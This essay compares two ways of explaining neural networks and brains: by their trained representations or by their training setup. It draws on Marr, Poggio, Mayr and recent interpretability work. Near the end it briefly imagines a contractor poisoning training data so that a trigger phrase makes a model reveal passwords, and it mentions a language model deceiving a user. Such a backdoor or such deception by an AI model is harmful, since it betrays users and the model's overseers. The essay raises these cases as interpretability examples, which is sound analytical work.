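# Explaining Intelligence by What Is Learned or by How It Is Learned

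## Two ways to explain a system that learns

There are two broad ways to explain a learning system, such as a brain or an artificial neural network. One is to describe the representations it uses now and the computations it performs on them. The other is to describe what produced the system: the experience it learned from, the goal that guided its learning, its initial wiring, and the rule by which experience changed that wiring. Biologists and neuroscientists argued over versions of this choice long before anyone trained a large neural network, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. AI researchers face the choice too, because they can inspect every number in a trained network, and often all of the code that trained it, and still be unable to say why the network does what it does.

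### Networks and training

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple, connected units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the answer on. The connection strengths are called weights, and the numbers the units pass on are called activations. In a trained network, the weights usually stay the same while the activations change with every input, so a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a bus produce different activations with the same weights.

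No single unit in a neural network can recognise a dog. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) describes perception and cognition as collective properties of a network, spread over many units. It also includes a calculation that shows why nobody sets the connections by hand. Even if each connection could only be on or off, a network of N units would have 2^(N×N) possible wirings, which is more than 18 quintillion for eight units. ResNet-50, a popular network for classifying images, has over 23 million adjustable numbers, and *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) puts frontier AI systems at hundreds of billions.

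Engineers choose four things and leave the weights to training. The architecture determines which connections can exist. The data are the examples the network learns from. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to reduce or increase, such as prediction error or reward. The learning rule is the procedure that changes the weights in response to the data. These four make up the training setup. The trained system is the network with the weights it has after training. An adult brain also counts as a trained system. Engineers usually save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint.

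The usual learning rule is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how much the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. The computer then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many times. In a network with millions of weights, the hard part is credit assignment, which means working out how much each unit contributed to the total error. The standard solution is backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers.

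### A line through three points

The smallest possible network has one input x, one weight w, and an output equal to w times x. Its graph is a straight line through the origin with slope w. Suppose the data are the points (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 7), and the objective is the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points. If w starts at 0, the gaps are 1, 3 and 7, and the objective is 1 + 9 + 49 = 59.

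The gradient here is 28(w − 2). At the start it is −56, and the minus sign means that raising w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent adds 0.56 to w, and the objective drops from 59 to about 32. The next two steps take w to 0.96 and 1.25. After twenty steps, w is 1.997, close to 2, the slope at which the objective reaches its minimum of 3.

One explanation of this trained system is "the slope is 2". From that alone, anyone can work out the output for any input, even one far from the training data, such as 10, which gives 20. The other explanation is "three points, squared error, gradient descent from zero". The slope can be calculated from this explanation, which also supports conclusions that the slope alone does not. For example, the same procedure without the third point gives a slope of 1.4. Nobody could work that out from the number 2, because three points lying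 exactly on the line would have produced the same slope.

Suppose the objective adds up the sizes of the gaps instead of their squares. Then every slope from 1.5 to about 2.33 gives the same total of 3, so the data and the objective no longer determine the slope. Gradient descent with small steps stops soon after it enters that range. It ends near 1.5 if it starts from 0, and near 2.33 if it starts from 5. This is an example of an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

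Architecture can supply one as well. Doerig and colleagues give the example of convolutional networks for vision, in which many units detect the same feature, each in a different patch of the image. A network that learns to detect something in one corner can therefore detect it anywhere in the image. This suits images, where the same object can appear anywhere, but not smell.

A few seconds of arithmetic are enough to get from one explanation of the line to the other, so it matters little which one we give. Nobody can do the same arithmetic by hand for a large network, which also has no slope to read off.

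### What there is to find inside

A complete list of a network's weights explains almost nothing about it. To explain what happens inside a trained system, researchers need larger units of description, and the basic one is the representation. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) defined a representation as a formal scheme for making certain information explicit. He used the example of numerals. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to spot a power of ten and hard to spot a power of two, while binary does the opposite. The choice of scheme also determines which operations are easy to do later, which is why multiplying is harder in Roman numerals than in Arabic ones.

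A learned representation is a pattern of activity inside a trained system that stands for something in its input or its task. Nobody chooses the representations in a neural network, so researchers have to discover what they stand for. A feature is a single property that the network represents. He and colleagues give edges and ears as examples in vision models, and the Golden Gate Bridge as an example of a concept. One unit may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for features as directions in the activations, meaning fixed ratios of activity across many units, rather than as single units. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. Researchers have reported circuits in real models, but this does not establish how much of a model's behaviour those circuits account for.

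### Marr's three levels

Marr was a neuroscientist who worked on vision, and his best-known idea is that an information-processing device needs explaining at three levels. He introduced the levels using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The top level, computation, covers what the register does and why that is the right thing to do. The register adds, and Marr derived this from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, returning an item should cancel its price, and the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles. Those four conditions define addition. The middle level, algorithm and representation, covers how the register adds. It might use decimal digits, add the smallest column first and carry when a column passes nine, or it might work in binary. The bottom level, implementation, covers the physical parts.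 A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's building set, that played a perfect game of tic-tac-toe.

He held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, so some facts need explaining at just one or two of them. For example, the physical mechanism of the eye mainly explains the afterimage people see after looking at a light bulb.

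Marr's three levels all describe the cash register at a single point in time. The top level includes a "why", which can mislead, but it explains why addition suits grocery bills, not how the register came to add. The three descriptions would be the same whether an engineer designed the register or it began by producing random totals and improved under correction.

The question of how a system learned therefore cuts across Marr's levels, and researchers can apply the levels twice, once to the learning and once to the result. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that earlier work in machine learning had mostly applied them to the learning. Their example is an analysis of the Deep Q-Network, a network that learns from reward which actions to take. They call such analyses useful for questioning design decisions but "orthogonal" to the question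 of what the network represents. He et al. apply the levels to trained networks, and one of their examples is a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects.

| Marr's level | Applied to learning (Deep Q-Network) | Applied to a trained system (language model) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Map observations to the actions that earn the most reward | Complete sentences grammatically |
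| Algorithm and representation | The learning algorithm | Find the subject, identify whether it is singular or plural, choose the matching verb |
| Implementation | Software choices, including architecture and optimizer | The particular neurons that encode the subject's number |

The right-hand column is much harder to fill in. Davies and Khakzar note that without some method of interpretation, a researcher can only call the activations the representation and the network's whole sequence of operations the algorithm.

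### Poggio's extra levels

Tomaso Poggio had worked out the levels with Marr in the 1970s. Their 1976 paper, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, gave an early version with four levels, listing mechanisms and hardware separately. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) called the lack of learning in Marr's book a "surprising omission", especially since Marr's own early papers were theories of memory. Poggio proposed a new list, from the top down: evolution, learning and development, computation, algorithms, and hardware or "wetware".

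His main reason was that an engineer who knows how to train a machine to recognise objects can reproduce the ability without knowing which algorithms the trained machine ends up using. He reported that some researchers had concluded that understanding at the level of learning was sufficient by itself as an explanation. Poggio thought this was oversimplified but close to the truth. He added that the same reasoning applies one level up, because someone who knew how to evolve learning machines would not need to understand how they learn. He held that a full scientific understanding needs every level.

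He also showed what an explanation at the level of learning might look like. By his rough count, changes in position, rotation and size give at least 100 million distinguishable images of a single object, while people can probably tell apart no more than a thousand types of dog. Most of the variety a visual system faces, on this estimate, comes from viewpoint. Poggio argued that the layered structure of visual cortex follows from the need to learn, during development, how to discount viewpoint, so that an animal can later recognise a new object from very few examples. This is a conjecture about the brain, and it explains the brain's present structure by what the brain once had to learn. (The same report dismissed deep learning networks as probably "just a distraction", a forecast that did not last.)

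Poggio printed two objections from colleagues at the end. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, and so belongs beside the vision system as a second column with the same three levels. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution was anything more than one particular learning algorithm, and doubted that anyone could completely describe a complex system "at the level of learning". The objectors seem to be right about the word "level", because Marr's levels describe a system at one time, while learning is a process the system goes through over a lifetime. Poggio more or less conceded this, saying that other arrangements might be logically better and that he wanted to capture what scientists now mean by understanding. The objections don't refute his larger point that an account of intelligence is incomplete without learning.

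Others have criticized the framework itself. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, Pillow (2024) observes that it predates deep learning, where the architecture and the learning rule are often fundamental to what a network can compute. He argues that for a problem like object recognition, it is hard even to write down a meaningful description at the computational level, and that the programs that eventually succeeded did so by learning from large datasets, an approach that does not fit neatly into the three levels. Poggio (2021), who helped develop the framework, had already written in *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence* that he did not believe it strictly applied to the brain and that he wanted researchers to study all the levels together.

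### How it works and how it came about

Biologists draw this distinction more clearly. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) divided the subject into functional biology, which studies how something operates, and evolutionary biology, which studies why it exists. He used "why" in the historical sense of "how come?" rather than "what for?".

Mayr's example was a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. He gave four causes for its departure, all legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species had evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain cues. The days had shortened past a threshold, which made it ready to migrate. A cold air mass came through on the 25th. Mayr called the day length and cold weather proximate causes because they acted on the bird's physiology. He called the winter food shortage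 and the inherited constitution ultimate causes, which natural selection had built into the species over thousands of generations.

He thought that many heated arguments in biology arose because one person was talking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones. He quoted the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who complained that earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb pointed out that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpole makes its legs grow. Both explanations are true, and they don't conflict.

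Learning is an awkward case in this scheme because it is history, but the history of one animal. Mayr treated it as a part of the genetic program that evolution had left open. A young cowbird raised in another species' nest seeks out other cowbirds without ever having seen one, because its genetic program specifies what they look like. A gosling's program specifies only the capacity to learn what a parent looks like, so the gosling follows the first moving object it meets and takes it for a parent.

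In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, made individual development one of four separate questions to ask of any behaviour. The other three are what causes it, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. He offered the list as a practical aid and did not claim that the division was logical. Taborsky (2014) objects that the questions are not logically separate, since explaining how a behaviour develops also requires considering its causation and survival value. Mayr's pair has had a similar reception. Fifty years on, *Cause and effect in biology revisited* found it still widely accepted, with both good and bad effects.

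AI research has split along roughly the same line. He and colleagues distinguish mechanistic interpretability, which mostly analyses networks after training, from developmental interpretability, which infers a network's computations from how its training progressed. The parallel with biology is loose, because an animal is born with much that it inherits through evolution, while a network often starts from random weights. Apart from what the network's architecture builds in, training has to supply what an animal gets from both evolution and upbringing.

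### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Why did this system give this output?" is a question about one system on one occasion. The fitted line returned 20 for the input 10 because its slope is 2. If a language model has just deceived a user, the corresponding answer would describe how the model represented the truth and the intention to deceive, and how these representations combined to produce the sentence. The answer can also be historical, for example that the line would have returned 14 without its third training point.

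An explanation of why systems trained in a certain way behave as they do is about a whole population of systems, and it may not explain what any one of them does. Mayr cited experiments in which two species of flour beetle competed in the same flour. At 29 degrees and 70 per cent humidity, *Tribolium castaneum* won 55 of 66 trials and *Tribolium confusum* won 11. A theory of how the two species fare in warm, damp flour could explain why *castaneum* usually wins without explaining any one of its 11 defeats. Mayr thought evolutionary theory was generally like this, good at explaining and poor at predicting. The same difficulty can arise with networks that share a training setup but start from different random weights.

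"How does one build such a system?" calls for a recipe, and people can use a recipe successfully without being able to answer either of the other questions. Poggio's argument for learning as a level is most slippery here, because it moves from reproducing an ability to understanding it. He acknowledged this, writing that what scientists accept as understanding changes, and that naming the gene responsible for a disease was once enough. Still, reproducing and understanding differ even in the simple case of fitting a line. Someone can get a good line from twenty rounds of gradient descent without ever having seen the formula that explains why the slope had to approach 2. That formula is the sum of each x multiplied by its y, divided by the sum of the squared x values, which here is 28 divided by 14.

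## The case for explaining intelligence by how it is learned

For a large neural network, a description of how it learns appears to be far shorter than a description of what it has learned, whereas for a line with one weight, stating the slope is as easy as describing the fitting. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn to read such code in an ordinary course. The trained network has millions of weights, and although anyone can inspect all of them, Lillicrap and Kording wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They concluded that people currently understand these networks best through the code that makes them. They also conjectured that the rules for how a brain develops and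 learns may be far simpler than the resulting brain.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording's argument rests on compressibility, meaning how short a description of a skill can be and still work. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to be unbeatable. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for Go. A few rules improve a beginner's play, but however many a player learns, the rules they haven't learned still contain a lot of information about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that Go has more than 10^(10^48) possible games, or 10^1600 if they count only plausible games, with about 100 reasonable options at each of 800 moves. Advice that eliminated half of the plausible games would still leave 5 × 10^1599.

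A huge number of possible games doesn't prove that a skill has no short description. Nim, in which players take turns removing counters from heaps, can have any number of possible games, given large enough heaps. Yet one short rule is enough for perfect play: write the heap sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leave an even number of ones in every column. Better evidence that skill at Go has no short description is that people have long tried to distil it into instruction books and have mostly failed.

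Lillicrap and Kording expect a system with human-like abilities to be even harder to compress, because much of what people know about the world consists of facts that don't follow from one another. In their example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No principle yields these facts, and probably no one is born knowing them. By the estimates they cite, people know roughly 30,000 categories of object and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. Short descriptions should exist only where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns.

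On this view, a description of a trained system has a short part and a long part. The short part is the architecture, objective and learning rule, which can be written down as equations. The long part comes from the data, and people cannot usefully communicate it to each other. Someone who was told the contents and label of every training image would still not grasp the whole. Researchers already follow this split when they publish. The papers on AlexNet, which won an image recognition contest in 2012, and AlphaGo, which beat champions at Go, set out the equations but give only what Lillicrap and Kording call "pointers" to the data. The short part is also more useful, because someone who knows the training setup can build variants for other tasks, while someone with only the finished weights can do little beyond the network's existing task.

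For the brain, the short part would be whatever the genes specify. Human DNA holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes, which limits the length of the inherited instructions for a brain. The adult brain is commonly estimated to have about 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit each, a list of them would take 12.5 terabytes, more than 16,000 times the limit, so the genes can't list the connections one by one. Still, 750 megabytes is about a thousand novels, which is too long for a compact theory. Lillicrap and Kording expect the true figure to be much lower, because DNA is highly redundant and most of its 20,000 or so genes probably don't code for anything about brains. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much information the non-coding parts contribute.

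### A programme for neuroscience

In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, Richards, Lillicrap, Kording and colleagues (2019) turned this way of thinking into a research programme. They argued that neuroscientists should concentrate on the brain's objectives, learning rules and architecture, the same three things that engineers design when they build artificial networks. Neuroscientists have traditionally recorded from a neuron, worked out what it responds to, and tried to assemble an account of the circuit from many such findings. The new programme instead aims to find an objective, learning rule and architecture from which those responses emerge without anyone building them in.

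Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) had already proposed parts of this idea in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*. They hypothesised that the brain optimises many objectives, and that these differ between regions and change as the brain develops.

Vision provides an example. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, notes that cells in the primate retina respond to light or dark spots, and that cells tuned to the orientation of an edge dominate only later, in the cortex. An ordinary vision network learns edge detectors in its first layer. When researchers restricted the connections leaving the early layers, as the optic nerve does in an animal, the network developed spot detectors in its early layers and edge detectors only in later ones. The order seen in primates may therefore result from the limited capacity of the optic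 nerve, and recording from a single retinal cell would not reveal this.

Lillicrap and Kording also suggest how laboratory research should change. Researchers who map the brain's wiring could look for large-scale anatomy and recurring motifs, which genes probably specify, and pay less attention to exactly which neurons connect to each other. Those who switch neurons on and off with light could target the signals that drive learning. Molecular biologists could focus on the chemistry that changes connections between neurons.

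It may be hard to work backwards from the brain to its training setup. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026), an article on modelling altered states of consciousness, cites a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual responses almost equally well. If that holds generally, researchers can't infer the brain's objective from a close match with recordings. The article also adds training data to the original three things for researchers to vary.

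### Thirty-seven logic gates

Steven Byrnes (2020), in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, reaches a similar position through a different argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with something like the breadth of human abilities.) His leading example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s. As Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* explains, Thompson used a chip whose internal logic he could completely rewrite. He let candidate designs compete, and the better ones survived to produce altered copies.

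The circuit that emerged had only 37 logic gates and did something that seems impossible with those parts. It behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Some of its transistors weren't acting as on/off switches, and parts of it influenced one another through electromagnetic fields or the power supply. Thompson didn't try to explain in his paper how it worked. Byrnes imagines that a good physicist, given enough time, could get a vague idea of the most important effects, and that a circuit with 370 gates would be much harder to understand.

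Thirty-seven gates can't hold much information, and the circuit had learned nothing about objects such as clowns or balloons, so Lillicrap and Kording's argument gives no reason to expect it to be hard to understand. It is hard to understand because evolution used any physical effect that helped, including effects an engineer wouldn't count as part of the design. Byrnes expects neurons to have dozens of such side channels, some of which evolution has probably put to use. For example, a dendrite, one of the branches that bring a neuron its inputs, also acts as a spring when something pulls on it. This worry applies much less to artificial networks, because they run as software and each unit does exactly what its equation specifies. Training can still combine the units in ways that no engineer would choose.

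Byrnes allows that finished systems can be explained, because he distinguishes a circuit's function from its implementation. In crustaceans, the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons, generates rhythms. According to a book he quotes, decades of work and a complete map of the connections haven't fully explained how, though he says he didn't check the underlying studies. But an engineer who needs a rhythm can produce one with a line of Python. Byrnes claims that whenever a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, and then write their own code for it. He is most confident about the neocortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning machine. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct may help in 500 situations, hurt in 499, and have no tidy rationale. He calls his view that people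 already vaguely understand the neocortex's algorithms a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

### How long is a description of AlexNet?

AlexNet allows a rough check on whether the training setup is the shorter description. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) reports that the network has 60 million parameters. It was trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

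| Part of the description | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | 100 lines of 80 characters | 8 kilobytes |
| Image labels | 1.2 million choices among 1,000 classes, about 10 bits each | 1.5 megabytes |
| Trained weights | 60 million numbers of 4 bytes | 240 megabytes |
| Images | 1.2 million at 256 × 256 pixels, 3 bytes per pixel | 236 gigabytes |

The figure for the code uses Lillicrap and Kording's 100 lines as an upper limit and excludes the software library the code calls. The figure for the images is based on a modest resolution and no compression, so it could easily be off by a factor of ten or more. But no plausible correction would change the order of the table. To fit into the 240 megabytes that the weights occupy, the images would have to average 200 bytes each, about enough for an 8-by-8 patch of coloured pixels.

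The weights are thus 30,000 times as long as the code, as the compressibility argument requires. But the complete training setup is about a thousand times as long as the weights. Lindsay, who also worked on the Richards proposal, raised this problem when she called the data set an "undeniably non-compact" component of deep learning and asked whether researchers will always have to include all of ImageNet in their description of how vision works.

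There is a general way to put her point. Running the code on the data from the same random starting point produces the weights, so the shortest possible description of the weights obeys, apart from a small constant, the inequality

length(weights) ≤ length(code) + length(data) + length(random seed)

where the seed is the number that fixes the random choices. For AlexNet this limit is useless, because a plain list of the weights is already far below it. For AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, it is very informative. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, with no human games, so the data term is close to zero and a fairly short program accounts for every weight. This is awkward for Lillicrap and Kording, who offered Go as their example of a skill with no short description. Strictly speaking, it has one. Nobody can use it to choose a move, though, without repeating an enormous amount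 of computation.

They already answer the data-set objection in their paper. They count the data as the part that nobody can compress or communicate, and claim only that people can understand how a learning system turns data into computation. That claim is more modest than "the training setup is short", and easier to defend. It also depends on pointers to the data being informative. "Photographs of a thousand kinds of object, with labels" takes up one line but conveys a great deal, because readers already know what dogs and buses look like and can fill in most of what the line leaves out. A pointer to a data set that nobody can picture, such as a large part of the text on the internet, explains less.

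Lindsay hoped that both the training data and the weights could be described more briefly. She suggested that a set of statistics might replace ImageNet, since generative models (networks that produce new images) already condense many complicated regularities of natural photographs. She also cites findings that a network can perform as well with a fraction of its weights, and that researchers could predict as many as 95 per cent of a model's weights from the other 5 per cent. Lillicrap and Kording's own reference list includes SqueezeNet, a 2016 network that matches AlexNet's accuracy in half a megabyte, a third of the size of ImageNet's labels alone.

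They answered this too, arguing that people still can't understand compressed networks in any meaningful sense. That seems right, and it fits their position that a description has to be compact before anyone can understand it. But it also means that compactness isn't enough, so the training code needs some merit besides being short.

### Where a structure came from

Knowing how a structure arose can correct mistakes about what it is for. Naomi Saphra (2023) opens *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, with the example of the cuckoo. For centuries Europeans believed that a nesting bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in her nest, and that she fed the chick out of something like Christian hospitality. Watching the bird at the nest does little to refute this belief, but studying how the cuckoo's way of life evolved makes it clear that the bird is being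 tricked.

Saphra, who studies how language models learn, thinks researchers often explain networks the way those Europeans explained birds. The researchers find a pattern in the finished model and propose a purpose for it. But the pattern may be a leftover, like the human tailbone. Saphra thinks certain highly selective neurons in image classifiers are leftovers from early training. A pattern may also be a side effect, or something a later structure needed in order to develop.

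In some language models, words with a close grammatical connection have similar representations. The model may have learned grammar, or it may have learned only that some words often occur together, as "football" and "match" do, and such pairs tend to be grammatically connected. The finished representations fit both explanations. Saphra says we can be more confident of the grammatical one, at least for some models, because of how they learn. They learn relationships between nearby words early, and they learn long-distance relationships more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases.

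She also describes nearly falling into the trap herself. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds and found that the results fell into clusters, which handled new inputs differently. The team suspected that the runs had got stuck in different basins. (A basin is a region of weight settings, surrounded by settings with higher error, that gradient descent can't easily leave.) But one cluster might have been an earlier stage of another, in which case some runs were only slower. The team couldn't tell which from the finished models, so they looked at checkpoints saved during training. Models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, which supported the idea of basins, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

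Researchers who study finished models can reply that they intervene as well as look for patterns, for example by switching off a neuron and seeing what the model can no longer do. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra answers that a neuron may interact strongly with much of the network, so switching it off may ruin the model's French even if the neuron has little to do with French in particular. She would be more confident that a structure and an ability are linked if they had appeared at the same time in training.

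Two things appearing together is only a correlation, and Saphra concedes that causal claims need interventions and that observing training can't answer every question. She also grants that some simple claims need no history, such as that certain neurons respond to certain properties of the input. She proposes only that anyone who analyses a trained model should repeat the analysis on several checkpoints, which is hard to object to where checkpoints exist. This doesn't make history the whole explanation. Calling a structure a leftover partly means that the finished network doesn't need it, and someone has to check that in the finished network.

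### Predict, intervene, design

Saphra also co-wrote a more ambitious version of the argument, *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026). In film-making, "fix it in post" means leaving problems on set for the editors to solve. The researchers think AI developers do much the same. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model's underlying bias did not change.

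The main theoretical argument for this approach is that an account of the training process applies to any model the process produces, while an account of one set of weights explains only one model. Suppose a researcher finds that neuron 347 in layer 8 of a language model detects indirect objects. If the model were trained again with a different random seed, a different neuron might detect them, so the neuron's position is an accident of one run. An explanation of why training produces an indirect-object detector at all would cover both models.

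Biderman and colleagues' own evidence qualifies this claim. They report that models trained in nearly the same way can develop different internal mechanisms and, as a result, behave differently on unusual inputs. An account of training may therefore cover every model only by giving the odds of each outcome, as a theory of flour beetles does for every trial. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular model will want to know which mechanisms it developed.

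Biderman and colleagues also suggest measuring progress by what an understanding of training allows people to do. The easiest step is to predict a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins. Intervening is harder, and means noticing during training that a model is going wrong and redirecting it. Designing a model is hardest, and means choosing its properties in advance and constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them.

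Formulas called scaling laws reliably forecast a language model's final prediction error from its size and the amount of computation used to train it, and AI companies use them to plan training runs. Researchers have had some success in extending these forecasts to test scores. For most other properties, Biderman and colleagues say, people describe trained models in great detail but rarely make predictions beforehand. They contrast this with Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the end of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that a moth with a tongue of that length must live there. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

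Design is much further off. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate recorded in US labour statistics. The obvious method, matching the share of women in the training images to that rate, doesn't work, and Biderman and colleagues know of no method that does. This is a fairly simple request about a single proportion, and the developer controls the data, objective, architecture and learning rule.

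### Following a recipe without understanding it

That failure recalls the weak point in Poggio's argument for learning, which is that engineers can follow a recipe without understanding why it works. Biderman and colleagues accept this. Somebody could predict a property by fitting a curve to past training runs, or obtain a desired one by trying enough configurations, without knowing what caused it. They therefore treat prediction, intervention and design as necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding. Their goal is a theory of why training produces the behaviour it does, and they oppose the "opaque success" of a recipe that explains nothing. Lillicrap and Kording have a less demanding standard. They think the equations offer real understanding because they support useful interventions and predictions, as well as replication.

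Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give reasons to doubt that the lower bar is enough. They point out that a researcher with the learning algorithm, settings, data and source code has a complete and perfectly accurate representation of how the weights will change, but can still be unable to predict even roughly what will happen. They call this problem learning opacity, and it is different from not knowing how a trained network reaches its answers.

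One of their illustrations from outside AI is a one-line rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If x starts at 0.51, the tenth result is about 0.530, but if it starts at 0.52, the tenth result is about 0.996. Nobody could predict that by looking at the rule, even though it is much shorter than any training program.

Their corresponding example in neural networks is the random distribution from which engineers draw the starting weights. They cite experiments in which changing one parameter of that distribution determined whether a network learned, and others in which the choice of distribution changed the error on new data by up to 12 per cent. These experiments, from 2010 and 2015, also show that the problem can be analysed. The researchers who ran them worked out how signals grow or shrink as they pass through the layers, and used the result to derive better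 starting distributions. So people can come to understand a recipe, but this takes theory and experiment, not just access to the code.

### Is there a temperature for networks?

The individual results of the one-line rule are erratic, but for almost any starting value, a third of them will, in the long run, fall below 0.25 and half below 0.5. The rule therefore has a simple description at the level of averages. Similarly, nobody can list the positions and speeds of all the gas particles in a room, but temperature and pressure summarise them well enough for accurate prediction and control. According to Lillicrap and Kording, many neuroscientists believe that the brain must have a compact middle-level description of this kind. If it does, and if trained networks do too, then explanations need not be limited to millions of weights or a page of training code.

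Lillicrap and Kording reply that the analogy with a gas fails. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and retain their past only briefly, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique, with a memory that in effect goes back to the animal's birth. They also argue again that the world is incompressible. A model of vision that works has to contain the facts about balloons and everything else, so it can't be compact at any level of description. They accept that compact descriptions that lose information, such as a model of how people compute eye movements, may be useful for prediction.

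Their reply is convincing against the idea that a middle-level description could replace the network. They set that standard early in the paper, where they say a useful "intermediate language" would let programmers write a strong image recogniser or Go player without training one. Few explanations would meet it. Nobody can reconstruct a particular gas from its temperature, and a doctor can explain a heart murmur without being able to build a heart. Someone who wants to know whether a language model is deceiving a user needs an accurate account of one aspect of the model, and the incompressibility of balloons has little bearing on whether such an account exists.

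Biderman and colleagues reject the argument, made by some researchers, that training is too complex and random for any meaningful theory. They reply that thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and genetics all use statistics to deal successfully with random processes, and that scaling laws are a partial theory of that kind for training. Lillicrap and Kording rejected the gas analogy for the trained brain, but they did not call the trained system unknowable. They allowed that brains might turn out to be more modular than artificial networks, or noisier in a way that simplifies them. They also thought that people might one day understand a network trained on ImageNet, and suggested that anyone who believes otherwise should look for a proof.

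## The case for studying trained systems, and what examining them has found

A network's training can affect its answers only through its weights. The finished weights and the input therefore determine the output, which is the simplest argument for studying the trained system directly.

The fitted line illustrates it. The points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) would have produced the same slope of 2 as the original data, and an engineer could have typed in the 2 by hand. All three lines agree on every possible input, so finding out which of them we have tells us nothing more about what it will return. In symbols, with w for the weights, x for the input and y for the output,

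P(y | x, w, history) = P(y | x, w)

The formula uses probabilities because language models usually pick each word at random from several likely ones. The formula holds only roughly for a brain, and only over periods too short for the connections between neurons to change.

A model's weights determine its output, but that is not quite the same as explaining it, so the model's training history can still be useful. Similarly, the position and speed of every particle in a room determine its temperature, but temperature is still worth measuring. People can also run a large model on one input at a time, but they can't tell from its weights what it will do on every possible input. Suppose a contractor confesses to adding a few hundred documents to the training data that teach a model to reveal passwords whenever a certain phrase appears. The confession would be redundant for someone who could read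 the weights perfectly, because they would already have found the phrase, but it would help everyone else.

### One setup, several solutions

The training setup also leaves open which solution a particular network has found. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on network internals, write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". (Saphra and Biderman, who make the case for studying training, are among the survey's authors.)

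Underspecification means that a training setup allows several solutions that behave differently on new inputs. A simple example is the line fitted by minimizing the total size of the gaps rather than the total of their squares. For an input of 10, the equally good slopes give predictions anywhere from 15 to about 23.3.

Large networks can fit the same training data in many more ways. A language model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" might first retrieve the fact that Dallas is in Texas and then the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Or it might have memorised a direct connection between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences. Both methods give the same prediction error on that sentence, but they would give different results for a small town that no training document mentions alongside its state capital. Experimenters have found networks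 that share a training setup but behave differently on new inputs, and nobody can tell from the training code alone which method a given model uses.

A defender of learning can reply that this applies only to an incomplete description of the setup. Adding the random seed and the order of the examples does determine a single solution, apart from small differences between machines. But for a large network, the only general way to find out which solution that is is to run the training, which produces a trained network to examine. A theory of inductive bias would be a better reply. Someone who knows the bias of gradient descent can predict, without inspecting the line, which of the equally good slopes it will reach. The argument from underspecification weakens as such theories improve.

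### Changing one part at a time

Researchers who have the weights can also stop a network partway through a computation, change some of its activations, let it continue, and see whether the output changes as their theory predicts. Neuroscientists do something similar when they stimulate or silence neurons, but they can rarely impose an exact pattern or repeat a trial with everything else the same. Testing the same theory by changing the training would require a new run, and the new weights might perform the task in a different way.

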